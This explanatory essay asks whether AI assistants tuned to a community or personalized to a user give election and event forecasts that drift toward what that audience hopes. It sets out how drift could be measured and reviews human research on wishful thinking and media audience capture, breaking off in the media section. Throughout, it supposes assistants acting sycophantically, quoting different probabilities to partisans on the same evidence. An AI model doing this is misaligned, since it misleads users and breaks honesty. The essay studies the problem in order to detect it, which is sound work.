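# Do AI assistants tuned to a community predict the outcomes that community hopes for?

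## Forecasts, tailored assistants and the question of drift

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini increasingly give answers that depend on who is asking. A company can train an assistant on one community's writing, give it standing instructions, or have it keep notes on each user's past conversations. People also ask these assistants to predict who will win an election, how a war will end, or where a share price will go. Since people tend to expect the outcome they hope for, an assistant adapted to them might give forecasts that lean toward that outcome.

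Suppose that two Ohioans ask the same assistant, in the same words and on the same day, for the probability that the Democrat will win the state's close Senate race in November 2026. The vote is a week away, and the same polls are available for both answers. One of them has spent months using the assistant to plan her volunteering for the Democratic campaign, and the other has used it to draft letters supporting the Republican. If she gets 58% and he gets 46%, at most one of those numbers can be the best estimate from that evidence.

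These two are invented, but real users do tell chatbots their politics. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and then weighed the Senate race with it. He called it "kind of a people pleaser". Johnson wanted help choosing, not a forecast, and his impression is only one person's. Still, his politics were then part of the conversation for any later question.

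### How many people ask chatbots about elections

The answer depends heavily on the wording of the question. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from mid-October 2026, only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, mainly to learn about candidates and check facts, though that is still over 20 million people (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

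Estimates are higher when the survey question is broader. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, so a large minority may do so at least sometimes. In a May 2026 poll described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of voters expected to seek political information from chatbots. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton group, gives a range of 8% to 40% of US adults.

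Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults use chatbots and 13% use them for news, while six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. These figures are self-reports about looking for information, and they don't show how many people ask a chatbot to predict a winner.

### What a forecast is and how to score one

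A forecast gives a probability, a winner or a figure for an outcome not yet known. "The Democrat has a 58% chance" and "the Democrat will win by two points" are both forecasts. "The Democrat has run a strong campaign" is not, because the election result cannot show it to be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) separates judgmental forecasting, which covers questions such as who will win the presidency in 2028, from time series forecasting, which extends a series of past figures. Most political questions call for judgmental forecasting.

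Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many candidates a 70% chance of winning, about 70% of them should win. A single race cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, since a 70% favourite loses three times in ten.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 70% chance in each of ten races and they win seven. Each win scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each loss scores (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. A hopeful Democrat who says 90% every time scores 0.01 on each win and 0.81 on each loss, for an average of 0.25. Someone who knows nothing about the races and says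 50% every time gets the same average, even though the hopeful Democrat picked the winner in seven of them.

The score also comes apart into pieces, which helps to locate an error of this sort. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a split that Murphy worked out in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so with seven wins in ten it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every forecaster. Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for poor calibration. It is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 for the hopeful Democrat and zero for the calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the credit for telling likely wins from likely losses, and it is zero for both because each gave all ten races the same probability.

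*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low Brier score can mean little by itself. If only one in twenty events on a list happens, a forecaster who answers 5% to every question scores below 0.05 without knowing anything about the events. The paper therefore compares each model with the base rate (the overall frequency of "yes") on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events.

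The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability he believes. An audience's approval lacks this property, because a room of Democrats may well prefer to hear that their candidate has a 60% chance of winning when the forecaster believes the chance is 50%.

### How well AI systems forecast now

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans. ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions drawn from prediction platforms,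 Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. AI systems caught up quickly. In the institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better).

Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*, objecting that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because humans and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question,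 a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been about 20 points. The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

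Most of these are specialised systems that run searches and combine several models, whereas a voter chatting about the midterms is using an ordinary model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put ordinary models about six months behind the specialised ones in November, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

Part of the success on prediction-market questions comes from the markets themselves, because ForecastBench supplies the current market price with these questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard by 11 August beat the price they received, once it corrected for the number of tests. Such a price is an anchor, an outside number on which a forecast can be based. Copying it is a good way to be accurate, and it would also give a Democrat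 and a Republican the same answer.

These contests measure forecasts directly, which makes them more relevant than any test of political opinions. But the questions include no information about a user, so a system could do very well on them and still change its forecasts when it has a record of someone's politics.

### Five ways to fit an assistant to an audience

An assistant's answers depend on its weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model), the text it is given, and any documents it looks up. Tailoring can change any of these.

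- Training on community text, such as a forum's posts or a partisan magazine's archive, changes the weights so that the model reproduces the patterns of that text.
- Training on community ratings also changes the weights, this time to make the model produce more of the answers that members of the group scored highly.
- Standing instructions leave the weights alone and change the text that the model reads before every conversation.
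- User memory adds notes about one person, taken from earlier conversations or a stored profile, to the text that the model reads.
- A choice of news sources changes which documents the search tool returns, and so the evidence on which the model works.

Community tuning means fitting a model to a group through text, ratings or standing instructions. Personalization means adapting answers to one user through memory, a profile, the user's custom instructions or the conversation so far. An assistant can have both. For example, a campaign could write instructions for a volunteers' chatbot that also keeps notes on each volunteer.

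Users often have personalization on without giving it much thought. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT's memory draws on past conversations even when the user never asked it to keep anything, and with memory off the model often still has access to the user's full name and rough location. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources. An outsider can therefore compare two answers but often cannot tell which part of the system made them differ.

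### Partisan optimism and its neighbours

Partisan optimism means giving the outcome one's own side wants a higher probability than the evidence supports. An assistant's side is that of the community or user it serves. Partisan optimism is easy to confuse with a political lean in opinions, a general tilt toward good outcomes, or sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear by more than the evidence in the user's words justifies.

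The Ohio race can show each of the four without the others. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance for the Democrat.

| Pattern | What the assistant does | Chance it gives the Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Political lean only | Tells every user that the Democrat's policies are better for Ohio | 40% |
| Tilt toward good outcomes only | Overstates the chance of a calm election day and a quick count, which both sides want | 40% |
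| Sycophancy only | Gives in to a gloomy Democrat who insists that the race is lost | 25% |
| Partisan optimism only | Stays neutral on policy, but after training on a Democratic forum gives every user the same inflated number | 55% |

The assistant with a political lean favours the Democrat and still predicts his defeat, as many honest partisans do. A study that finds left-leaning answers to questions about taxes or abortion has therefore measured an assistant's opinions, but not the probabilities it assigns to outcomes.

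A pessimistic Democrat wants her candidate to win but expects a loss, so an assistant that follows her belief shifts its forecast away from the outcome she wants. When a user is hopeful, belief and wish agree, and sycophancy produces partisan optimism. A test that uses only hopeful users therefore cannot show whether the model is following the belief or the wish.

### Measuring drift

Judging partisan optimism requires knowing what the evidence supports, and in a close race nobody knows that exactly. Drift is easier to measure. It is the difference between forecasts for the same question, on the same date and evidence, when only the audience changes:

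drift = p(A | tuned to A's supporters) − p(A | tuned to A's opponents)

For the two Ohioans, the difference is 58 − 46 = 12 percentage points. A positive number means that the forecasts shift toward what each audience hopes for, and a negative number toward what it fears. The difference can be computed before the election.

Testers need to define "the same evidence" carefully. If a user reports that she knocked on two hundred doors in Toledo and found unusual enthusiasm, she has supplied a little evidence, and a small change in the forecast is reasonable. Saying only that she votes Democratic supplies almost none. Source selection also complicates the comparison, because its whole effect is to change what the model reads. A tester can give both versions the same articles, which isolates the model's own contribution, or let each run its own searches over the same web on the same day, which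 measures the full effect of the tailoring.

An assistant rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so some gap between audiences will appear even if the audience makes no difference. Repeating the question many times for each audience allows the gap between audiences to be compared with the variation within each one. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If σ is 5 points, the standard error with one run per audience is about 7 points, so the Ohioans' gap of 12 could be chance. Twenty runs per audience reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points, and a gap of 12 would then be very unlikely to arise by chance.

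Forecasts with zero drift can still be wrong, since both audiences may get the same wrong number. The optimistic assistant in the table gives Democrats and Republicans the same 55% forecast, so comparing its answers to the two groups would show no difference. Comparing its forecast with that of an assistant trained on a Republican forum would reveal the optimism.

Ordinary accuracy scores are also poor at detecting drift, and a little algebra shows why. Let q be the true probability, m the average of the two audiences' forecasts and d the drift. The expected Brier score, averaged over the two audiences, is

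q(1 − q) + (m − q)² + d²/4

A drift of 12 points adds 0.12²/4 = 0.0036 to the Brier score. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.020, more than five times as large. A developer could therefore see a benchmark score improve for a year without noticing that the assistant tells one group of users that their candidate is the favourite and tells the other group that the same candidate is behind.

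### The argument for expecting drift

Why expect any drift at all? The case for it has five premises.

1. Communities overrate their own side's chances.
2. Sources that serve a community are rewarded for agreeing with it.
3. Tuning an assistant to the community carries over the community's views, or rewards the assistant for agreeing with them.
4. The effect reaches the probabilities as well as the tone.
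5. Outside evidence, such as polls and market prices, does not cancel it.

If all five hold, drift should be positive. But they are separate empirical claims, and some are more secure than others. Even someone who gave each an independent 80% chance should put the chance that all five hold at about one in three.

The argument could most easily do without its premise about media, because a model can pick up a forum's optimism directly from its posts. Media still matter as a source of text for training and search, and as an older example of the same incentive.

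An assistant can be tuned on a community's writing or on its members' ratings of responses, and the two methods may lead to different forecasts. Partisans write a great deal about their fear of losing, so a model trained on their text could reproduce that fear. A model trained on their ratings learns to produce what they like to read, which may be more cheerful than what they write.

The claim with the least direct evidence is that a shift in an assistant's tone also shifts the probabilities it gives. The Algorithms+Elections Project compared ChatGPT's answers with memory on and off and found a small shift in slant toward the user's own party, but it did not ask for forecasts. An assistant might well describe each user's party in friendlier words and still quote every user the same polling average.

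Whether outside evidence cancels the effect probably depends on the question. As a rough model, suppose a forecast puts weight w on outside evidence and the rest on the audience's outlook. If Democrats would say 65% and Republicans 35%, the drift between the two audiences' forecasts is (1 − w) × 30 points. If the assistant gives a market price a weight of 0.9, the drift is 3 points, which few users would notice. For a question with no market or polls, such as whether a ceasefire will last the winter, w might fall to 0.5, and the drift would be 15 points.

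## Wishful thinking in human predictions

Supporters usually expect their candidate to win. Hayes found this in the 1932 US presidential election, when over 90% of Roosevelt's supporters and over 70% of Hoover's expected their candidate to win. Granberg and Brent reported in 1983 that about 80% of people expected their preferred candidate to win in the presidential elections from 1952 to 1980. *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election* (Smith, Windschitl and Crawley, 2026) reviews this history and adds a survey from the day before the 2020 vote. Among the survey's 329 participants, 86.1% of those who preferred Biden and 81.8% of those who preferred Trump expected their candidate to win.

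Psychologists call this correlation the preference–expectation link. If voters were evenly split and their hopes were unrelated to their expectations, 50% would expect their own candidate to win, however popular each candidate's chances seemed. For example, if 70% of each camp expected the Democrat to win, then 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans would expect their own candidate to win, an average of 50%. A figure of 80% is therefore far more than chance would produce. However, supporters of fringe candidates often expect to lose, and Granberg and Brent found a slightly weaker link in years with a clear favourite.

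People recognise that other people's hopes influence their predictions. Smith and colleagues asked a third of their participants what someone on the other side would predict. Most of the Biden supporters (93.0%) thought a Trump supporter would predict a Trump win, and most of the Trump supporters (74.4%) thought a Biden supporter would predict a Biden win. Both groups then made partisan forecasts themselves.

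Before the 2016 election, Rose and Aspiras asked people to look at the world through the eyes of someone with a different voting preference, and the participants' forecasts became less partisan. Smith and colleagues adapted the same instructions and found no benefit, either in the predicted winners or in the stated probabilities. Their data suggest that any improvement was less than a third as large as in the earlier experiment. The results might differ because Smith and colleagues promised everyone a dollar for a correct prediction and ran their survey a day before the election instead of a month before.

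### How far apart the two sides' probabilities are

Asking people who will win reveals little about how likely they think that outcome is, because someone who puts Biden's chance at 51% and someone who puts it at 99% give the same answer. Delavande and Manski (2011), in *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, instead asked an internet panel of American adults for the percent chance that they would vote for each candidate and the percent chance that each would win.

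In mid-September 2008, people who saw no chance of voting for Obama gave him on average a 40% chance of winning, while people certain to vote for him gave him 65%. The gap was slightly wider in the 2010 races for governor, where the corresponding groups gave the Democrat 32% and 63%. Across elections, the predictions of committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 percentage points, so the invented Ohioans' 12-point gap would be modest by human standards.

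The gap was smaller among people with more schooling, but it did not disappear. The curves that Delavande and Manski fitted to the 2008 data imply a gap of about 37 points among committed voters with 12 years of schooling or less, and about 18 points among those with 16 years or more. For the 2010 governors' races, the figures are about 38 and 29.

Delavande and Manski had not expected such large differences, because news reports had given everyone access to the same polls. As Obama's position in the polls improved between mid-September and the end of October 2008, the median estimate of his chances rose from 45% to 50% among people who ruled out voting for him and from 60% to 80% among his committed supporters. The gap between the two groups grew from 15 to 30 percentage points.

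### Why hopes and expectations go together

A Democrat may expect her candidate to win because she wants him to, which is wishful thinking. But she may also have chosen him partly because he seemed likely to win. Most of her friends may be Democrats, so the opinions she hears favour him, or she may follow news that emphasises his good polls. She might even expect him to lose but, out of loyalty, say in the survey that he will win.

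Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010), in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, tested whether voters come to expect a win for the candidate they prefer, or come to prefer the candidate they expect to win. They followed young voters who had not yet committed to a candidate, and measured their preferences and expectations four times in the month before the election. In the first case, a voter's preference at one time should predict how her expectation changes by the next, while in the second, her expectation should predict how her preference changes.

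The results supported wishful thinking, since preferences shaped later expectations but not the reverse. The effect was larger among people who identified strongly with a party, and it held when the researchers controlled for how popular the voters thought each candidate was. Uncommitted voters suited this test because their preferences could still change, but they are an unusual group. A good debate could also make a voter like a candidate first and raise her estimate of his chances a week later, without any wishful thinking.

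Delavande and Manski also followed the same people over time. When someone's stated chance of voting Democratic rose by 10 points between surveys, their estimate of the Democrat's chance of winning typically rose by 2 to 3 points. This shows that fixed differences between people don't fully explain the link between preference and prediction, but it doesn't show which change caused the other.

Like-minded company is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because it can be reasonable to infer other people's views from one's own. Psychologists call this tendency the false consensus effect, but Dawes argued in 1989 that it need not be an error. Suppose a voter considers every split of the electorate equally likely before counting her own vote for the Democrat. By Bayes' rule, she should then give the Democrat a 75% chance of a majority. A Republican in the same position should give the Democrat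 a 25% chance. But once both have seen a poll of a thousand people, their own votes should barely change their estimates. This kind of inference therefore can't easily explain a 25-point gap in a heavily polled presidential race unless people ignore or distrust the polls.

People's surroundings seem to have some influence on their predictions. *Wishful Thinking and Social Influence in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* analysed state-by-state probabilities from more than 19,000 people and found that both party and home state played a role. Republicans gave McCain higher chances and were less accurate overall. Partisan news could influence predictions in the same way as like-minded neighbours, by giving each side a different selection of facts.

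Experiments can rule out most of these alternatives by randomly assigning which outcome people hope for. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed 269 students the same six minutes of video from the end of a close college basketball game. Each student was assigned a team by coin toss and promised a candy bar if that team won. The students had no earlier loyalty to either team, and no like-minded friends or partisan news to sway them. The experimenters stopped the video with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball and was one point behind. When asked which team would win, 75.4% of the students named their own.

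### Asking who will win and asking how likely it is

Park and colleagues asked other students in the same experiment which team was *more likely* to win. This is logically the same question, with the same two answers. But only 48.9% of these students chose their own team, as one would expect if the candy bar had no influence.

A second experiment, with 314 participants, used photographs from an obstacle race in which a runner named Hobie held a narrow lead over one named Cody. Participants whose runner won would get a pleasant task afterwards, and the others would have to write about a time they had lost. Most of Hobie's supporters predicted that he would win, however the question was worded. Among Cody's supporters, 82.3% said that Cody would win, but only 44.2% said that he was more likely to win. The wording made a difference only for Cody's supporters, because Hobie's supporters already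 had evidence for the outcome they hoped for.

Park and colleagues think people hear "who will win?" partly as an invitation to follow a hunch. In a separate test, participants rated that question as asking more for a hunch and less for an assessment, though the difference was small. The probability question didn't always remove the bias. In the race, 84.7% of people assigned to Hobie judged him more likely to win, compared with 55.8% of those assigned to Cody. The real voters in the 2008 and 2020 surveys also gave partisan answers when asked for percentages.

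This difference matters for an assistant that learns from a community's writing because people rarely use percentages when they argue about politics. On a party forum, they mostly predict that a candidate will win or lose, and people show the most bias in predictions of this kind.

### Where desire enters

People might settle for less evidence for a conclusion they want, or wanting it might change how they see the evidence. Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, tried to separate these possibilities. Their 147 participants looked at grids of squares in two colours and predicted the colour of a square drawn at random. The researchers made one colour more desirable and varied the number of squares in that colour.

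They analysed the answers with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence that moves up and down until it reaches one of two thresholds. The person then gives the answer for that threshold. Desire can make the tally start closer to the threshold for the hoped-for answer. If the evidence is perfectly balanced and the tally starts 60% of the way from the other threshold to that one, the person will give the hoped-for answer 60% of the time. Desire can also make the same squares count for more when they favour the hoped-for colour.

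Strueder and colleagues found that people start out leaning towards the answer they hope for and also weigh the evidence in a way that favours it. The second effect is more worrying because it continues as more evidence arrives, whereas strong evidence can overcome an initial leaning. The study used colours on a grid, which is very different from politics, but an earlier study found something similar with polls.

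Niemi, Woodring and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan mathematical processing of political polling statistics*, gave voters simple arithmetic problems before the 2012 election. In one problem, voters had to work out how many of 523 residents of an invented county would vote for Obama if he led Romney by 57% to 35% (the correct answer is 298). Romney's voters gave answers that were too low on average, while Obama's voters were accurate. When Romney had the large lead, Obama's voters underestimated his votes and Romney's voters were accurate.

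Wanting a candidate to win was not enough to produce this error, since Romney voters who expected Obama to win did not underestimate Obama's lead. Niemi and colleagues also found that partisans underestimated the opposing candidate before the 2016 election, and in both years the partisan errors largely disappeared after the election. Participants were doing arithmetic on fictional polls, so the results measure how people read evidence rather than what they forecast. They suggest one reason why public polls fail to bring the two sides together.

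### What happens when accuracy pays

If people give partisan answers only to cheer for their side, they should stop when a correct answer earns money. Simmons and Massey (2012) tested this in *Is Optimism Real?* with 770 fans of the National Football League (NFL). About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted a game between two other teams. Each fan would receive a gift certificate worth either $5 or $50 for a correct prediction.

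The share of fans who picked their favourite team was 81.0% with a $5 prize and 75.7% with a $50 prize, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of these picks were sensible, since slightly more than half of the fans supported the better team. Simmons and Massey therefore used the betting line to identify the better team in each game, and compared the fans with neutral participants. The odds of picking the stronger team were about a fifth as high for fans of the weaker team as for neutral participants.

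Simmons and Massey tried to find out whether $500 would have worked when $50 did not. They looked only at "true believers", the participants who gave their pick more than a 50% chance, would be more surprised if it lost than if it won, rated their motivation to be accurate at the maximum, and said they genuinely believed their prediction. The 313 who met all four conditions were still optimistic about their own teams, though somewhat less than the whole group.

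Payment has a much larger effect on partisan answers about facts. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions with partisan implications, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another. When they also paid people for saying they didn't know, the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

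Their model of the survey answer explains why the second payment helped. Suppose that a respondent believes the answer flattering her party has probability p of being correct. She gets pleasure c from cheering for her party and a payment I for a correct answer, with both measured against the value she puts on answering honestly. She gives the flattering answer when

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

If p is 0.3 and she gets no payment, she will cheer if it gives her a pleasure of at least 0.4. With a payment of 1, she needs 0.8, so fewer people will cheer. But if p is 0.5, the pleasure she needs is zero whatever the payment. Someone who has no idea of the answer loses nothing by giving the flattering one, and only a reward for "don't know" gives her a reason not to.

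The same reasoning applies to elections. In a close race, many voters think the chances are nearly even, so naming their own candidate costs them almost nothing in expected winnings. Payment could therefore leave their answers unchanged even if they were only expressing support. This objection applies to any study that pays only for naming the right winner, which makes the true-believer test important to Simmons and Massey's case.

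Researchers can encourage accuracy by asking for it as well as by paying for it. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked about unemployment, federal debt and other economic facts in two national surveys. Some respondents could earn $1 or $2 per correct answer. In the second survey, another group instead read a message saying that there were right and wrong answers and that accuracy would help the researchers. Both treatments reduced the partisan differences in answers, by about half according to Prior's summary in *Washington Monthly*.

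These studies asked about facts that were already known, whereas *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) asked for forecasts. About 1,000 Americans in September 2024, and a similar number in March 2025, predicted inflation over the next year. Some would receive a fixed $4 a year later, and others up to $10 depending on their accuracy. Without the accuracy bonus, supporters of the party out of the White House predicted higher inflation in both surveys. Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% after Trump took office, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. The bonus reduced the partisan gap by about 70%, and the difference between the parties' averages was no longer statistically significant.

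| Study | What people answered | Incentive | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Massey | Winner of a football game | $50 instead of $5 | Picks of own team fell from 81.0% to 75.7%, not a significant change |
| Bullock and colleagues | Political facts | Small payment for correct answers | Partisan gap fell by about 55–60% |
| Bullock and colleagues | Political facts | Payment for correct answers and for "don't know" | Gap fell by about 80% |
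| Prior and colleagues | Economic facts | $1–$2 per correct answer, or an appeal | Gap fell by about half |
| Rholes and Wabitsch | Inflation over the next year | Up to $10 for accuracy | Gap fell by about 70% |

The football fans are the exception in this table. Like voters, they were predicting a contest between two sides, but most of them also followed the sport and had just seen the season begin. Few people follow inflation that closely, and an unpaid forecast of 12% may reflect someone's opinion of the president more than a calculation about prices. Elections probably fall between football and inflation. Smith and colleagues offered all participants a one-dollar bonus for a correct prediction, so their study can't show what difference payment made, but it does show that a strong link between preference and prediction can persist with a bonus of that size.

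### Markets, spending and war

*Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) examines trading during the 1988 presidential race on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small University of Iowa exchange where people bet their own money. Traders tended to buy shares in the candidate they supported. The market price still forecast the vote accurately, which the researchers attributed to a minority of active traders who showed less bias and set the prices.

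People can also place large bets for reasons other than belief. Rothschild and Sethi, in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2016), examined trading on the exchange Intrade in the last two weeks of the 2012 campaign. One trader accounted for about a third of the money bet on Romney, and lost nearly $4 million. He may have been very confident, or he may have been trying to keep Romney's price up and make the race look closer than it was.

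Evidence is mixed on whether partisan optimism affects household spending. In *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (2023), Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou found that people became much more optimistic about the economy when their party won the White House in 2008 or 2016. Spending records showed no matching change. This fits the idea that many people answer surveys to cheer for their party rather than to report what they expect, although Rholes and Wabitsch cite other work in which partisan sentiment did affect spending.

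Professionals are also prone to wishful thinking. Kempf and Tsoutsoura, in *Partisan Professionals* (2021), matched credit rating analysts to their voter registrations and compared analysts who covered the same company in the same quarter. Those who did not belong to the president's party downgraded companies more often. A rating is a judgment about the risk of default, and analysts have careers to protect, so they are unlikely to be just cheering for their party, as survey respondents might. Rholes and Wabitsch cite a 2025 study by Kay and colleagues that found a partisan gap in professional economic forecasters' predictions of growth but none in their predictions of inflation.

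War is the area with the least direct evidence. Historians have long argued that wars often begin because both sides expect to win. If one government puts its chance of victory at 70% and its enemy puts its own at 60%, at least one of them is too confident, because the two chances can't add up to more than 100%. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues tested a version of this in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006) by having volunteers play the leaders of rival countries. Players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack.

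But the players were forecasting their own performance, and people often overrate their own skill even when they aren't taking sides. A citizen who hopes for her country's victory is more like a football fan, who has no control over the game. Fans clearly overestimate their teams, and their predictions, like those of the two governments, add up to more than is possible. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* describes a study in which Love, Kopeć and Guest asked NFL fans how many games their own teams would win. The average answer was 9.6, which adds up to 307 wins across the league, 51 more than the schedule allowed. Citizens at war probably make the same kind of error, but neither the wargames nor the football studies show how large it is.

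### When the gap shrinks

Hard evidence brings the two sides' predictions closer together. German parties usually have to agree on a coalition after an election, so it can remain unclear who will govern even once the votes are counted. In *Wishful thinking in response to events*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues asked 2,019 Germans before and after the 2021 election which parties would govern. The share who named the coalition that eventually formed, between the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats, rose from 10.9% before the election to 61.0% after it.

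Expectations became less partisan for most parties. The estimated effect of liking the Greens on expecting them in government fell from 0.38 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 would mean that warm feelings moved someone from being certain a party would be excluded to being certain it would be included. The effect did not grow for any party. But even after the result, people who felt warmest toward the parties in a proposed coalition rated its chances about 21 points higher, out of 100, than people who felt coldest. The difference was still about 10 points among the plausible coalitions after allowing for betting odds.

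Supporters of every party learned from the result, contrary to the common picture of partisans as people who reject unwelcome news. But they had started from different expectations and didn't change them enough to agree. In the 2008 campaign, the gap between the medians widened as Obama's lead became clearer, which shows that ordinary polls can be less effective than an election result at bringing expectations together.

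Wishful thinking can persist despite experience, and it varies with personality. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) found that football fans' predictions became more accurate over a season but remained optimistic. *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future* (Barnfield and Johns, 2025) reports a survey of 1,697 British adults that measured hope as a personality trait, meaning a tendency to believe that one's goals are achievable. Only people who scored higher on this trait overrated their own party's chances. Good polls or favourable expert commentary raised less hopeful supporters' expectations, bringing them closer to those of more hopeful supporters.

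The first premise of the argument for drift therefore holds for elections and sport, although the size of the effect is uncertain. None of these experiments compared paid and unpaid probabilities for an election, so we can only guess how much of the 25-point gap of September 2008 was belief and how much was cheering. If payment worked as well for elections as it did for inflation, the gap would shrink to about 8 points, but if voters are more like football fans, most of it would remain. The whole gap is unlikely to be cheering, because the basketball and grid experiments show that desire can affect a forecast even when there is no party to cheer for.

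Errors on opposite sides can also cancel. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (2012) found that its respondents' combined predictions were more accurate than both Intrade and FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts, even though individuals were biased. The average of Delavande and Manski's 40% and 65% is about 53%, much closer to 50% than either camp's figure. An assistant trained on one camp's writing would lose this benefit because its training text would not include the opposite error.

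An assistant tuned to a community's posts would also learn from claims that members make to show support, even if they don't believe them. Paying survey respondents for correct answers can separate what partisans believe from what they say, but forums don't pay for accuracy. A post declaring that the Senate race is already won adds the same words to the training text whether or not its author believes it. For a model trained on posts, the partisan gaps in unpaid surveys may therefore be a better guide than the smaller gaps that remain when respondents have money at stake.

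## Audience capture in news and commentary

Partisans get many of their forecasts from newspapers, television hosts, pollsters and podcasters, and most of these sources lose money or influence when their audience leaves. Audience capture happens when a source comes to say what its audience rewards it for saying. The reward may be subscriptions, viewing figures, praise or fewer angry emails.

*Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026), a paper on climate news, describes outlets that adjust their coverage to an increasingly vocal and demanding segment of their audience. The people who complain loudest are probably committed partisans, who are the most optimistic about their own side's chances. An outlet that responds to them could become more optimistic than its typical reader.

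A commentator is captured only if the audience's reactions changed what he says, so agreement between them does not prove capture. Suppose a radio host in Toledo predicts every week that the Republican will win the Senate race, and most of his listeners are Republicans. The station's owner may have told him to say so, or he may believe it for the same reasons his listeners do. He may also have said it for years and attracted Republicans from all over Ohio. The best evidence of capture is therefore a change that follows a reaction from the audience, or a gap between what he says on air and in private.

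### When readers dislike unwelcome news

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, worked out what newspapers would do if readers disliked news that contradicts their beliefs. In their model, a newspaper receives some data d and prints n = d + s, where s is the slant it adds. A reader who believes b and pays a price P gets the utility

U = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of having a newspaper, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much she dislikes being contradicted. The newspaper earns most by choosing the slant that suits her best, which gives

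n = (φb + χd) / (φ + χ)

The printed news is a weighted average of what the reader believes and what the data show. Suppose every reader believes the Democrat leads by 6 points, while the polls show a tie. If readers dislike slant and contradiction equally, the newspaper reports a lead of 3 points. It can do this without printing anything false, by leaving out some of the polls that are worse for the Democrat.

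A second newspaper would not help these readers, because it would print the same 3-point lead and compete only on price. Competition has a different effect when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from a 6-point Republican lead to a 6-point Democratic lead. A single newspaper that wants to sell to all of them reports the tie. Two competing newspapers split the readers, with one reporting a Democratic lead of 4.5 points and the other a Republican lead of 4.5. Even the most hopeful Democrat would prefer a report of a 3-point Democratic lead. The newspapers move this far apart because they can charge more when they don't have to undercut a similar competitor.

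Free websites don't compete on price, so two of them competing for visitors might both move toward the middle. The model's extreme result therefore applies better to paid news than to free news. Mullainathan and Shleifer also point out that someone who reads both newspapers can recover the facts, since each prints what the other leaves out.

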